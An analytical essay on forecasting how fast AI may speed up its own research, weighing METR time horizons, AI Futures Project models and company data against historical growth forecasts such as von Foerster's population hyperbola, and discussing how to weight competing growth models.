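AI has not replaced human researchers, so r alone does not determine whether growth accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two other numbers: the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%, and the percentage by which capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. If the product is above 1, AI progress can keep accelerating without growth in staff or compute.

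Their tentative calibration uses the ECI. The product exceeds 1 if each additional ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, roughly 60% of what is needed, based on engineers' reports of the help they get. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and see ample evidence that the figure has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

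Feedback that is too weak to sustain an acceleration can still make progress much faster. Let s be the product of the three numbers. If other inputs keep growing steadily, the growth rate of efficiency eventually settles at 1/(1 − s) times what it would be without feedback. An s of 0.41 makes growth about 1.7 times as fast, and an s of 0.6 makes it 2.5 times as fast. A company could therefore see AI nearly double its pace of progress and then see that pace level off. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a threshold that a system can pass before any acceleration becomes visible, and finds that rapid progress can also occur below it.

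But with a λ of 0.5 and inputs growing at 1.10 a year, progress takes about two years to get most of the way to its new rate. If AI raised the rate 1.7-fold within a single year, the feedback is probably stronger than 0.41, or was still getting stronger during that year.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe ways an acceleration could stop. AI might improve only some of the algorithms that go into a model, for example those whose results a program can check quickly. If two processes each use half of a model's compute and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient, total efficiency only about doubles. Some algorithms are also close to a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve by at most a factor of two. Capability might also accelerate only in the narrow skills useful for AI research, with little effect on the wider economy.

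### The parameter that dominates the AI Futures models

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. One of the models behind it extrapolated METR's time horizons. In that model's accelerating case, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

If the horizon's first doubling takes time D and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take D/(1 − d) in total when d is below 1. With a first doubling of 151 days, the horizon becomes infinite after about four years if d = 0.9, after a little over five years if d = 0.92, and never if d = 1.

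This formula does not include the horizon from which the curve starts. In a 2025 critique, the pseudonymous writer titotal objected that the accelerating curve therefore reached its end point within a few years almost regardless of how capable current AI systems were, and that it fit METR's past measurements poorly. The forecasters corrected some mistakes that titotal found but kept the accelerating case. They mainly argue that AI will at some point be able to do any task that people can do, however long, with a fair chance of success. The horizon would then be infinite, and it can only become infinite if the doublings speed up at some stage.

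This argument assumes that long tasks are difficult, but many are just a long series of easy steps. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance per hour of making an unrecoverable mistake. Its 50% horizon is then 69 hours, even if it can do every step. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, and only an error rate of zero makes it infinite. If developers halved the rate at regular intervals, the horizon would keep growing exponentially forever. METR's longest tasks have both more steps and harder steps than its shortest, so its data does not show whether current systems are limited by the number of steps or by their difficulty.

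AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the earlier models with one that also calculates how AI speeds up its own development. It predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than they did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. As a commenter on titotal's critique pointed out, the new model still includes the parameter d. It is now the ratio of the progress needed for one doubling of the horizon to the progress needed for the previous doubling.

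With the default settings, changing d from 0.92 to 1 delays superintelligence (defined in the model as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) from July 2034 to some time after 2045. With parameters chosen to reproduce a takeoff in 2027, changing d from 0.85 to 1 delays it from December 2027 to November 2034.

These values of d are hard to distinguish using past horizons. The earlier example had 15 AI models over three years, with an average doubling time of 151 days. If d is 0.92 and progress is otherwise steady, the doubling time falls from about 200 days to 110 over that period. The resulting bend in the trend is about one and a half times its standard error, so the usual test would detect it only about a third of the time. The forecast varies by more than a decade across values of d that are consistent with the data, so the choice of d has to rest on an argument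 such as the one about infinite horizons.

### The update of 10 November 2026

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They infer from METR's figures that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive settings, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speed-up at least that large by November 2026 below 4%. Zvi reports that Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up, of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

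They stress that speeding up progress 1.7-fold is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, that speedup requires making employees about 2.6 times as productive.

To use the new figure, they ran many simulated futures with their existing model and parameter ranges, discarded those that did not match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, and looked at what happened next in the rest. The milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also made several simpler extrapolations.

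| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much each ECI point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
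| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported productivity gains | mid-2028 |

Research taste here means the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Lifland and colleagues got later dates when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because the simulated futures that passed only the first filter had usually accelerated even more steeply over the summer.

All the forecasters in the group now expect this milestone in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo previously gave it a 50% chance of coming before 2029, and *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland as saying he moved his median from about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Zvi, who wrote that article, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat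 under 50%.

Most of the dates in the table rely on figures from inside one company, and some rely on what its staff report about themselves, so the dates are less independent of each other than they look. Lifland and colleagues say that such self-reports may be too favourable.

When something happens that had less than a 4% chance under a model, the model may be wrong, but discarding the simulations that don't match assumes that it is right and that the outcome was just unlikely. The remaining simulations come from the edge of the original distribution, where its exact shape matters most and nobody has tested it. Lifland and colleagues explored several reasons why their model had missed, including different parameter values and changes to its structure, but they call this analysis highly preliminary and could not reach strong conclusions. They also warn that their hurried post may contain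 modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

Matching on 1.7 also ignores the error in that number. METR's range for the total speed-up was 1.3 to 3, and AI's share of it is a guess. Suppose a forecaster's median for AI's contribution was 1.25, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more, and treat the width of METR's range as a 90% interval around the new estimate of 1.7. Combining the two with Bayes' rule gives a speed-up of about 1.4. A forecaster who now thinks the old range was too narrow, which is reasonable after such a surprise, would end up closer to 1.7. The filter sets the speed-up to 1.7, and starting from 1.4 instead would give later dates.

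### What happens on real research tasks

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks forecasts like these describe benchmarks rather than research. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he uses figures that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published about the tasks their researchers give AI agents. He calculates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. METR horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. The original *AI 2027* scenario's forecast was too high by a factor of more than 100.

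Part of the gap comes from how people measure human time. METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applied at OpenAI, it would reduce the 33 to about three. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the gap between METR's tasks and randomly selected tasks at AI companies at a factor of two or three, and finds no sign that this gap is growing rapidly. It puts the 50% horizon on software tasks whose results are cheap and easy to check at about 20 times METR's.

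Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or about two years at 151 days per doubling. Naam makes this point himself, so his argument depends more on his other claim, that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than METR's chart would imply.

In OpenAI's own summary, by contrast, the agents' success rate doubled between March and October on tasks of two to four hours and nearly tripled on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are enough to draw a METR-style success curve for each of the two months and read off the horizons.

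| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizon at 50% success doubled about every 150 days, similar to METR's trend since 2023, while the horizon at 80% success hardly changed. Both sides can therefore be right about the same data. The success curve became flatter because the agents improved more on long tasks than the March curve would suggest, and task length now predicts their success less well.

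The 80% figures are less certain because they take a curve based on tasks of two to eight hours and extend it down to tasks of about 15 minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, almost double the March figure. Naam's 16-minute figure includes an adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks and for faulty tools, so its agreement with the table is partly luck.

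A flat curve makes sense if the kind of task matters more than its length. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If these kinds of work are complements, the tasks that agents do badly will take up a growing share of researchers' time. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI expected this in its September report and named compute as another constraint that could grow as other bottlenecks shrink.

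The rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate, and OpenAI warns that changes in what they delegate may explain part of the improvement. The measured improvement could be too large if researchers learned which tasks suit the agents, or too small if they began to delegate harder tasks of the same length. Testing the agents every month on a fixed sample of old tasks would remove the problem.

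### What each side can answer

The success level that matters depends on how companies use the agents. A researcher who supervises several agents can discard failed attempts, so a 46% success rate on half-day tasks may save a lot of time if failures are easy to spot. An AI that runs a research programme alone needs to be reliable, because its errors carry over into later steps. The slow growth at the 80% success level is therefore better evidence against the early arrival of a superhuman AI researcher than against the speed-up that METR estimated. METR based that estimate mostly on the growth of test scores rather than on task horizons, so Naam's gap does not refute it.

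Naam can reply that scores may rise faster for other reasons. He argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier, and Imas and Garicano's analysis of spending supports him. OpenAI's results also give him some support. Its internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024, even though the use of agents grew rapidly in that period. The comparison is loose because the periods overlap and the two versions may differ.

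The value researchers place on the agents also points to a moderate effect. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, losing 40% of the labour slows research about as much as losing a 1.3-fold speed-up, and losing 30% of the compute corresponds to losing a 1.2-fold speed-up. Both are well below 1.7. The questions were hypothetical and covered a short period, and the answers may not apply to Anthropic, but respondents at least had to compare AI with something they know the value of.

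The other crux is judgment, or research taste, which forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assume will keep improving. The most direct evidence that it is improving comes from *TasteVal*, a benchmark from P-Zero Research that compares AI with 24 human experts on eight tasks from real AI development. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), AI's score has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the cost. The benchmark tests how well AI designs experiments and interprets the results, but not how well it chooses problems, because the experts had already chosen them.

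AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tested something closer to the whole job. Agents received the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days and thousands of dollars in credits. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. The agents had given up their most ambitious aims within the first day, often based on poor data, and finished with more than half of the budget unspent. The evidence is limited because there were only two cases and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were judging. The test also gives no growth rate, so a forecaster can accept the result and still expect agents to pass such a test within a year.

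At OpenAI, people still supply most of the ideas. The pretraining researchers credited humans with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one researcher credited the agent with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring named only human ideas for both models. Infobae reports that one researcher had no confidence that the human advantage would last.

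Both sides want more evidence. Cotra, quoted in Mother Jones, calls for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", and Naam thinks Anthropic is irresponsible to withhold the data behind METR's conclusions. Cunningham and colleagues list what companies could publish without revealing their methods: how fast their algorithms become more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The first two would narrow the estimates of r, and the third would show whether AI is contributing ideas or only carrying them out.

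## Trying the methods on growth series whose outcome is known

Nobody can yet check a takeoff forecast for 2030. But people have long fitted growth curves to population, economic output and technology, and many of their forecasts were for dates that have now passed.

### The population hyperbola

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They assumed that people help one another to survive, so that a larger population grows faster in percentage terms. They fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

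N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. With an exponent this close to 1, each doubling takes about half of the time left before the date of infinity. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the consequences: a doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, interviewed, points out that the paper gives an error of 5.5 years either way.

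The formula fitted well, with a typical deviation of about 7% from the 24 estimates. Von Foerster and his colleagues also made a rough version of the expanding-window test. They calculated that, with the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date of infinity to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought the extrapolation was short because it went only 4% beyond a record of almost two thousand years, but that is 4% in years, and the forecast covered infinitely more doublings than the record. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a hyperbola with a date around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well, judged by eye.

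The table compares the formula with actual population figures. Most come from Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023). The 1998 figure is from the economic historian Brad DeLong (1998), and the last is a UN estimate for July 2026, reported in Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026).

| Year | Actual population | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 2 billion | 1.9 billion |
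| 1960 | 3 billion | 2.8 billion |
| 1987 | 5 billion | 4.7 billion |
| 1998 | 6 billion | 6.5 billion |
| 2022 | 8 billion | 42 billion |
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | infinite in November |

In 1987 *Science* published Stuart Umpleby's article *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993.

The growth rate had peaked thirty years earlier, at 2.3% in 1963, and has since fallen to 0.9%, according to Our World in Data. When the paper came out in 1960, the formula's own growth rate, 0.99 divided by the number of years left, was only about 1.5%. The real population was growing faster than that, and the lead it built up hid the slowdown. From late 1983 onwards, the formula implied growth above 2.3%, more than the world's peak rate. By then, anyone comparing growth rates could have seen that the formula was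 failing, even though it remained a good forecast of total population for another ten years.

Those three decades of accuracy were also weaker evidence for the hyperbola than they looked, because the population less than doubled in that time. Steady growth of 2% a year from 3 billion in 1960 gives 5.8 billion in 1993, close to the hyperbola's 5.6 billion.

Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Our World in Data names three main reasons: women gained better access to education and paid work, fewer children died, and bringing up children became more expensive. Demographers had expected the slowdown, since many countries had already gone through it.

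### A mechanism behind the same curve

A good mechanism can produce the same hyperbola. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea. More people have more ideas, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the population. For most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer ones, so the population's growth rate was also proportional to its size. In symbols,

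dP/dt = c · P², which gives P = 1 / (c · (T − t))

where P is the population, c is a constant and T is the date of infinity. This is von Foerster's curve with an exponent of exactly 1.

Kremer also tested a prediction of his model that doesn't depend on the fit. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from one another. If people produce technology, the regions that began with more people should have advanced faster, and they did. On Flinders Island the population died out. Five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in their crops and animals, but this prediction could not have come from a curve fitted to world population.

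The mechanism also shows that the feedback could fail if better technology stopped leading to more people. In Kremer's fuller model, population growth can fall once incomes are high enough, as it did in reality. The equivalent warning sign for AI would be software efficiency gains that no longer lead to more useful research.

DeLong's population figures give a rough check of the proportionality. The last column of this table shows the annual growth rate divided by the geometric mean of the populations at the start and end of the period. If Kremer's simple equation held exactly, that column would be constant.

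| Period | Population, in millions | Growth per year | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 to 50 | 0.03% | 1.99% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 1.33% |
| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 0.21% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 0.28% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% | 0.38% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.51% | 0.55% |
| 1850–1900 | 1,200 to 1,800 | 0.81% | 0.55% |
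| 1900–1950 | 1,800 to 2,500 | 0.66% | 0.31% |

Larger populations grew faster over the long run. Between the first period and the late nineteenth century, the population rose about a hundredfold and its growth rate about 29-fold. But the relationship is loose. In the first millennium AD, the population was more than twice as large as in the millennium before, but grew only about a third as fast. This is hard to see on a logarithmic chart of population, where a curve can pass close to every level while getting many of the growth rates wrong.

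### One explosion or a series of steps

Economists have fitted similar curves to gross world product, the total output of the world economy. David Roodman (2020) models it as a hyperbolic process with random shocks, in which the growth rate tends to rise with output. Because of the shocks, the model gives a probability distribution for output at each date instead of a single curve. He fitted it to estimates going back to 10,000 BC, most of which lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's distributions. The model implies that output will almost certainly explode, with a median date of 2047. A later version (Roodman 2026) gives the same median.

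The model fits two periods less well. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than predicted, by a margin that would occur about 10% of the time under the model, and growth in recent decades has been too steady. The recent misfit matters more for the forecast. At today's level of output, the model predicts growth of about 7% a year, while the richest economies have grown by about 2%. The forecast therefore treats the slowest part of the acceleration as already complete, which makes its date too early even for someone who accepts the equation. Roodman does not take the date literally, and concludes in a draft of the paper that the good fit suggests an unstable human system more than one destined to keep growing.

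In a well-calibrated model, about a fifth of independent observations should fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles. Having most of them there means that the distributions are too wide or the data too smooth. Smooth data are quite likely here, given how historians constructed the early estimates.

Robin Hanson (2000) used the same kind of long series and found that a few exponentials fit it well. In one version, the economy passes through three modes of growth, each with its own doubling time:

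| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144-fold |

A doubling every 6.3 years would mean growth of almost 12% a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown, and Hanson has since used a figure of about 15 years. In Hanson's model, output grows at a steady rate until a new way of producing things starts a new mode. If that mode were 144 to 246 times as fast as the industrial one, output would double every 9 to 16 days. Roodman's model instead predicts an explosion because output is already high. Two earlier transitions are very little evidence from which to predict the date or speed of a third.

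Ben Garfinkel's 2020 essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that the early data cannot settle this. Many of the estimates are little more than informed guesses, built partly from assumptions about growth. According to Hanson, DeLong filled the long gap in the output series by using a straight-line relationship he had found between population growth and output per person. The relationship seemed to hold from about 1850 to 1950, and DeLong used it to estimate output per person for earlier periods, so his estimates rise wherever population growth rises. A model in which growth increases with output will fit these figures well, partly because they already contain a similar assumption.

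The studies are also less independent than their number suggests, because Kremer, DeLong and Hanson all rely on population estimates by the same two historians, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, for the last 12,000 years. The hyperbola could still be right, but Garfinkel's objection means that the best evidence for acceleration comes from the last few centuries, where a smooth curve and a single industrial break are hard to tell apart. A smooth curve and a single break are also hard to tell apart in METR's series.

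In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) proposes a single mechanism to explain both the long acceleration of growth and the steady growth of the last 150 years in the most advanced economies. For most of history, higher output led to more people, more capital and more technology, which together sped up growth. Once higher incomes stopped leading to more children, the feedback through population ended and growth settled at a steady rate. AI could restore this feedback if companies can use output to build more AI workers. But the forecast then depends on how well AI replaces human labour, which we cannot learn from the historical series.

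### Testing consequences other than fit

When several models fit the same series, testing their other predictions may help tell them apart. Charles Jones tested a class of economic growth models this way in 1995. In these models, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, so they could explain steady growth in the United States only if the number of researchers was steady too. Jones found that the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million in 1987. According to the models, growth should have become about five times as fast, but productivity growth showed no upward trend.

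In the research-input equation, Jones's result rules out the combination λ = 1 and β = 0. He kept the rest of the theory and let ideas get harder to find. Other economists kept constant returns by assuming that a larger economy has more products, so the number of researchers per product stays the same. Jones's evidence therefore decisively ruled out the simple models but did not show which model should replace them. The growth series alone would not have ruled out the simple models, because it looked the same under all of these models.

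William Nordhaus asked whether the economy was approaching a singularity, in a paper first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. His model produces one if computers and software can easily replace other inputs. He worked out which signs should appear beforehand, including faster productivity growth, more capital per unit of output and a larger share of income going to capital. Most of these signs were absent. Capital's share had risen, but too slowly to suggest a singularity was near.

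A small calculation shows why such signs can appear early. Suppose computing capital grows by 20% a year relative to labour and the elasticity of substitution between them is 2. The ratio of computing's share of income to labour's share then rises by 10% a year. Starting from 1%, computing's share reaches 10% after about 24 years and 50% after another 22. During the first period, the share grows tenfold while computing's contribution to economic growth rises by less than two percentage points, from 0.2 to 2. The contribution reaches 10 points when the share reaches 50%.

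Nordhaus's data predate current AI systems, so his results are not evidence about 2026. A fast takeoff might also begin inside a few AI companies and show up late in national statistics. But his method applies well to takeoff models. Before looking at the data, a forecaster lists what else should change if the model is right, such as the share of research spending that goes to AI agents, and when each change should become visible.

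### What sixty-two technologies show

Single famous series say little about how often a method works. Béla Nagy and colleagues assembled a larger sample in 2013, with the costs and production of 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware. They compared six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting each one to the early part of a series and predicting the rest. The two best-known formulas are

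Moore's law: ln(cost) = a − m · t

Wright's law: ln(cost) = a − w · ln(cumulative production)

where t is time and a, m and w are numbers that the fit estimates. Wright's law made the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. Production of most technologies grew roughly exponentially, and if its logarithm rises by g a year, Wright's law turns into Moore's law with m = w · g. An analyst cannot tell from such a series whether experience or the passing of time made the product cheaper. The difference would matter if production suddenly grew faster, as it would for AI if companies sharply raised their research effort.

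Doyne Farmer, who worked on that study, and François Lafond then asked how far off such forecasts usually are. In a 2016 paper they treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes by an average amount each year plus a random shock. Using m past yearly changes to forecast τ years ahead, the variance of the error is about

σ² · (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The term τ comes from future shocks, which add up year by year. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated average change, which the forecaster repeats every year. Thousands of hindcasts on 53 technologies agreed well with a version of this formula that allows for correlation between successive shocks.

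The same formula can give error bands for the time horizon. METR's January 2026 figures imply about 2.1 doublings a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 3.2 since then, so 0.8 doublings is a plausible rough value for σ. With six yearly changes in the record, the 95% bands are as follows.

| Forecast distance | Band around the central forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 year | a factor of 3.2 either way |
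| 3 years | a factor of 10 either way |
| 5 years | a factor of 27 either way |

The factor for three years rises from 10 to about 18 with the correlation that Farmer and Lafond found typical. Even without that correlation, the band is about twice as wide, in doublings, as the band from Moss's straight line at a similar distance, because the line assumes a constant underlying growth rate.

A forecaster starts from the latest value, extends the average yearly change, and widens the uncertainty band with distance. Once the forecast covers a longer period than the record, most of the uncertainty comes from error in the average change, so this is a sensible point to stop relying on the trend. METR's latest horizon estimates are much noisier than most price data, so for those the forecaster should start from an average over several recent models and add the measurement error to the band.

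These bands allow the growth rate to vary around a fixed average. They do not cover a lasting change in that average, so a forecaster who expects AI to speed up its own development has to add that possibility separately.

### Forecasts that kept expecting a plateau

Solar power is the best-known case of forecasters expecting a slowdown too soon. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reproduces a chart by the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares actual installations with the forecasts in successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. Yearly installations kept growing, but each new edition started from the higher level and again forecast that they would level off or fall slightly.

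The agency's outlooks were wrong in the same direction for years, which shows that their policy assumptions left out something important, probably the way falling prices and growing sales reinforced each other. The agency can fairly defend any one edition as a scenario based on stated government policies rather than a best guess, but many people used the outlooks as forecasts.

Alexander's other example is the UN's projections for countries with falling birth rates, where the UN kept forecasting that the fall would slow down. The UN's projections of total world population have been more accurate, and Our World in Data says they have a good track record. Von Foerster made the opposite mistake from the solar forecasters, extending a curve just as its cause was disappearing.

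Sometimes growth does plateau. The air speed record rose through several generations of engine and has stayed at about 3,500 km/h since 1976. According to Alexander, the last type of engine reached its limit and nobody had enough reason to pay for a better one. An engineer and an economist could have predicted this from what they knew about engines and military budgets, without fitting a curve.

### How far these cases give a base rate

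The technology hindcasts come closest to a base rate, because Nagy and colleagues applied the same test to every series in a large collection. These hindcasts support a constant percentage rate of improvement as the default for the next few years, with bands that widen as Farmer and Lafond describe. The sample is still selective, because long price series exist only for products that people kept making, and Farmer and Lafond left out technologies that had shown no clear improvement. A trend chosen before its success is known will probably do worse.

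The famous cases cannot show how often explosions or plateaus happen. People remember von Foerster's paper for its date, and they share the solar chart because the forecasts look foolish. Alexander collected failed plateau forecasts, including the sigmoid fit to METR's data, so his list cannot give their failure rate. A collection of trends that stopped, such as air speed, would give the opposite impression. For hyperbolas, there is barely more than one independent case, because the date in Roodman's model has not arrived and the population and output series share much of their data.

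A fair sample would start from an old source, such as a 1970 statistical yearbook, and follow every technology in it, including those that failed. Until someone does this for accelerating trends, the historical cases are more useful for showing how forecasts go wrong. For population, solar power and air speed, knowing the cause would have improved the forecast more than a closer fit would have.

### The rule that a trend lasts as long again

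Forecasters who don't know what drives a trend sometimes use Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. Alexander proposes it as the default for AI. He counts seven years since the start of the "scaling era" in 2019, so the trend should continue for about another seven, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

The rule follows from one assumption, that the present is a random moment in the life of the trend. If the trend has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next x years is then

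x / (T + x)

which gives 2/9, or 22%, for T = 7 and x = 2. There is a 50% chance that it ends within another T years, so seven years is the median. Alexander calls it an average, but the average under this formula is infinite, because a few trends would last enormously long.

Much depends on which trend the forecaster has in mind. For November 2026, the formula gives:

| Trend | Age | Chance that it ends within two years |
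|---|---|---|
| Rapid AI progress since 2019, as Alexander counts it | 7 years | 22% |
| Faster pace since reasoning models, September 2024 | 2.2 years | 48% |
| Anthropic's pace since October 2025 | 1.1 years | 65% |

An "end" here means any change of pace, so the rule does not predict whether growth will slow down or speed up. Someone who expects AI to accelerate its own development can accept all three figures.

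The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people tend to ask how long a trend will last when it has just become spectacular or begun to cause trouble. The rule also leaves out everything known about the trend's causes, such as how many chips companies have ordered for next year.

The rule can fail badly, as it did for world population. In 1960, von Foerster's record of accelerating growth was about 1,960 years long, so the rule gave a 0.15% chance that the acceleration would end within three years. The growth rate peaked in 1963. Counting only from 1750 raises the chance to 1.4%.

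## Weighting the remaining models and fixing the next test

A forecaster who has compared fits, run held-out tests and studied the causes of progress will usually still have several growth curves left. Choosing one and dropping the others would hide much of the uncertainty, so the usual solution is to combine their forecasts:

p(y) = w₁ · p₁(y) + w₂ · p₂(y) + …

Here pₖ(y) is the probability that curve k assigns to outcome y, and wₖ is that curve's weight. The weights add up to 1.

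### Three ways to set the weights

Bayesian model averaging sets the weights by Bayes' rule:

wₖ ∝ prior probability of curve k × p(data | curve k)

Bayesian model averaging weights each curve by the probability that it is the true one, which makes sense only if one of them is. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) warns that the method's main assumption can limit its usefulness in the social sciences. Statisticians call a list of candidate models M-closed if it includes the true model and M-open if it doesn't. Any list of AI growth curves is almost certainly M-open, and Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, call Bayesian model averaging flawed in that case. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to whichever wrong curve fits best.

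They recommend stacking instead. The analyst chooses the weights that would have made the combined forecast most accurate on data left out of the fits, by maximising

Σᵢ ln(w₁ · p₁(yᵢ) + w₂ · p₂(yᵢ) + …)

where pₖ(yᵢ) is the probability of observation yᵢ according to curve k, fitted without yᵢ.

Suppose curve A gives a probability of 0.6 to six of ten results and 0.2 to the other four, while curve B swaps the two probabilities. With equal priors, Bayesian model averaging gives A a weight of 3⁶/(3⁶ + 3⁴), or 90%. With a hundred results in the same proportions, A gets almost 100%, even though B predicts 40 of them better. Stacking gives A 70% in both cases.

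However, ten results are too few to determine the stacking weight precisely. Any weight on A between 40% and 100% gives a total log score within 0.6 of the best. The record of AI progress includes only about fifteen frontier models, so stacking weights for growth curves are similarly imprecise. Weights that work well for forecasts six months ahead may also be wrong for forecasts of 2032.

Yao and colleagues also tested a shortcut called pseudo-BMA, which weights each model in proportion to e raised to its ELPD and so ignores sampling error. They stabilised the method by repeatedly giving the observations random weights and averaging the resulting model weights, and suggest this version when stacking takes too much computing.

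Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, points out that a weighted combination of models cannot reproduce every possible truth. Suppose one model attributes faster progress to spending and another attributes it to AI labour, and each predicts one extra doubling of the time horizon next year. If both causes are at work, the horizon may gain two extra doublings, but every weighted average of the two forecasts is centred on one. For single-number forecasts, *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) mentions that predictions might improve if the weights don't have to add up to 1. This could help when all the models err in the same direction, but it doesn't carry over to probability distributions, which must add up to 1.

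If a forecaster thinks the data cannot rank the curves and has no other reason to prefer one, the simplest choice is to weight them equally. Each idea's total weight then depends on how many versions of it are on the list. Adding a third formula for accelerating growth to a list with two gives acceleration more weight without any new evidence.

When the data barely separate the models, the prior largely determines the answer. Moss makes this point in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, writing that "your priors rule here". If one forecaster gives accelerating growth a prior probability of 20% and another gives it 60%, a Bayes factor of 1.5 in its favour raises those probabilities only to 27% and 69%. Stacking has the same problem, because many sets of weights then score about equally well, and equal weights are themselves a prior. Forecasters should state their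 prior weights and the reasons for them, such as the record of older technologies or an argument about AI labour.

### Combining Moss's three dates

Moss's average dates for a horizon of 125 years are July 2032 for the straight line, June 2030 for the power law and December 2029 for the quadratic. With equal weights, these three dates average to the end of December 2030.

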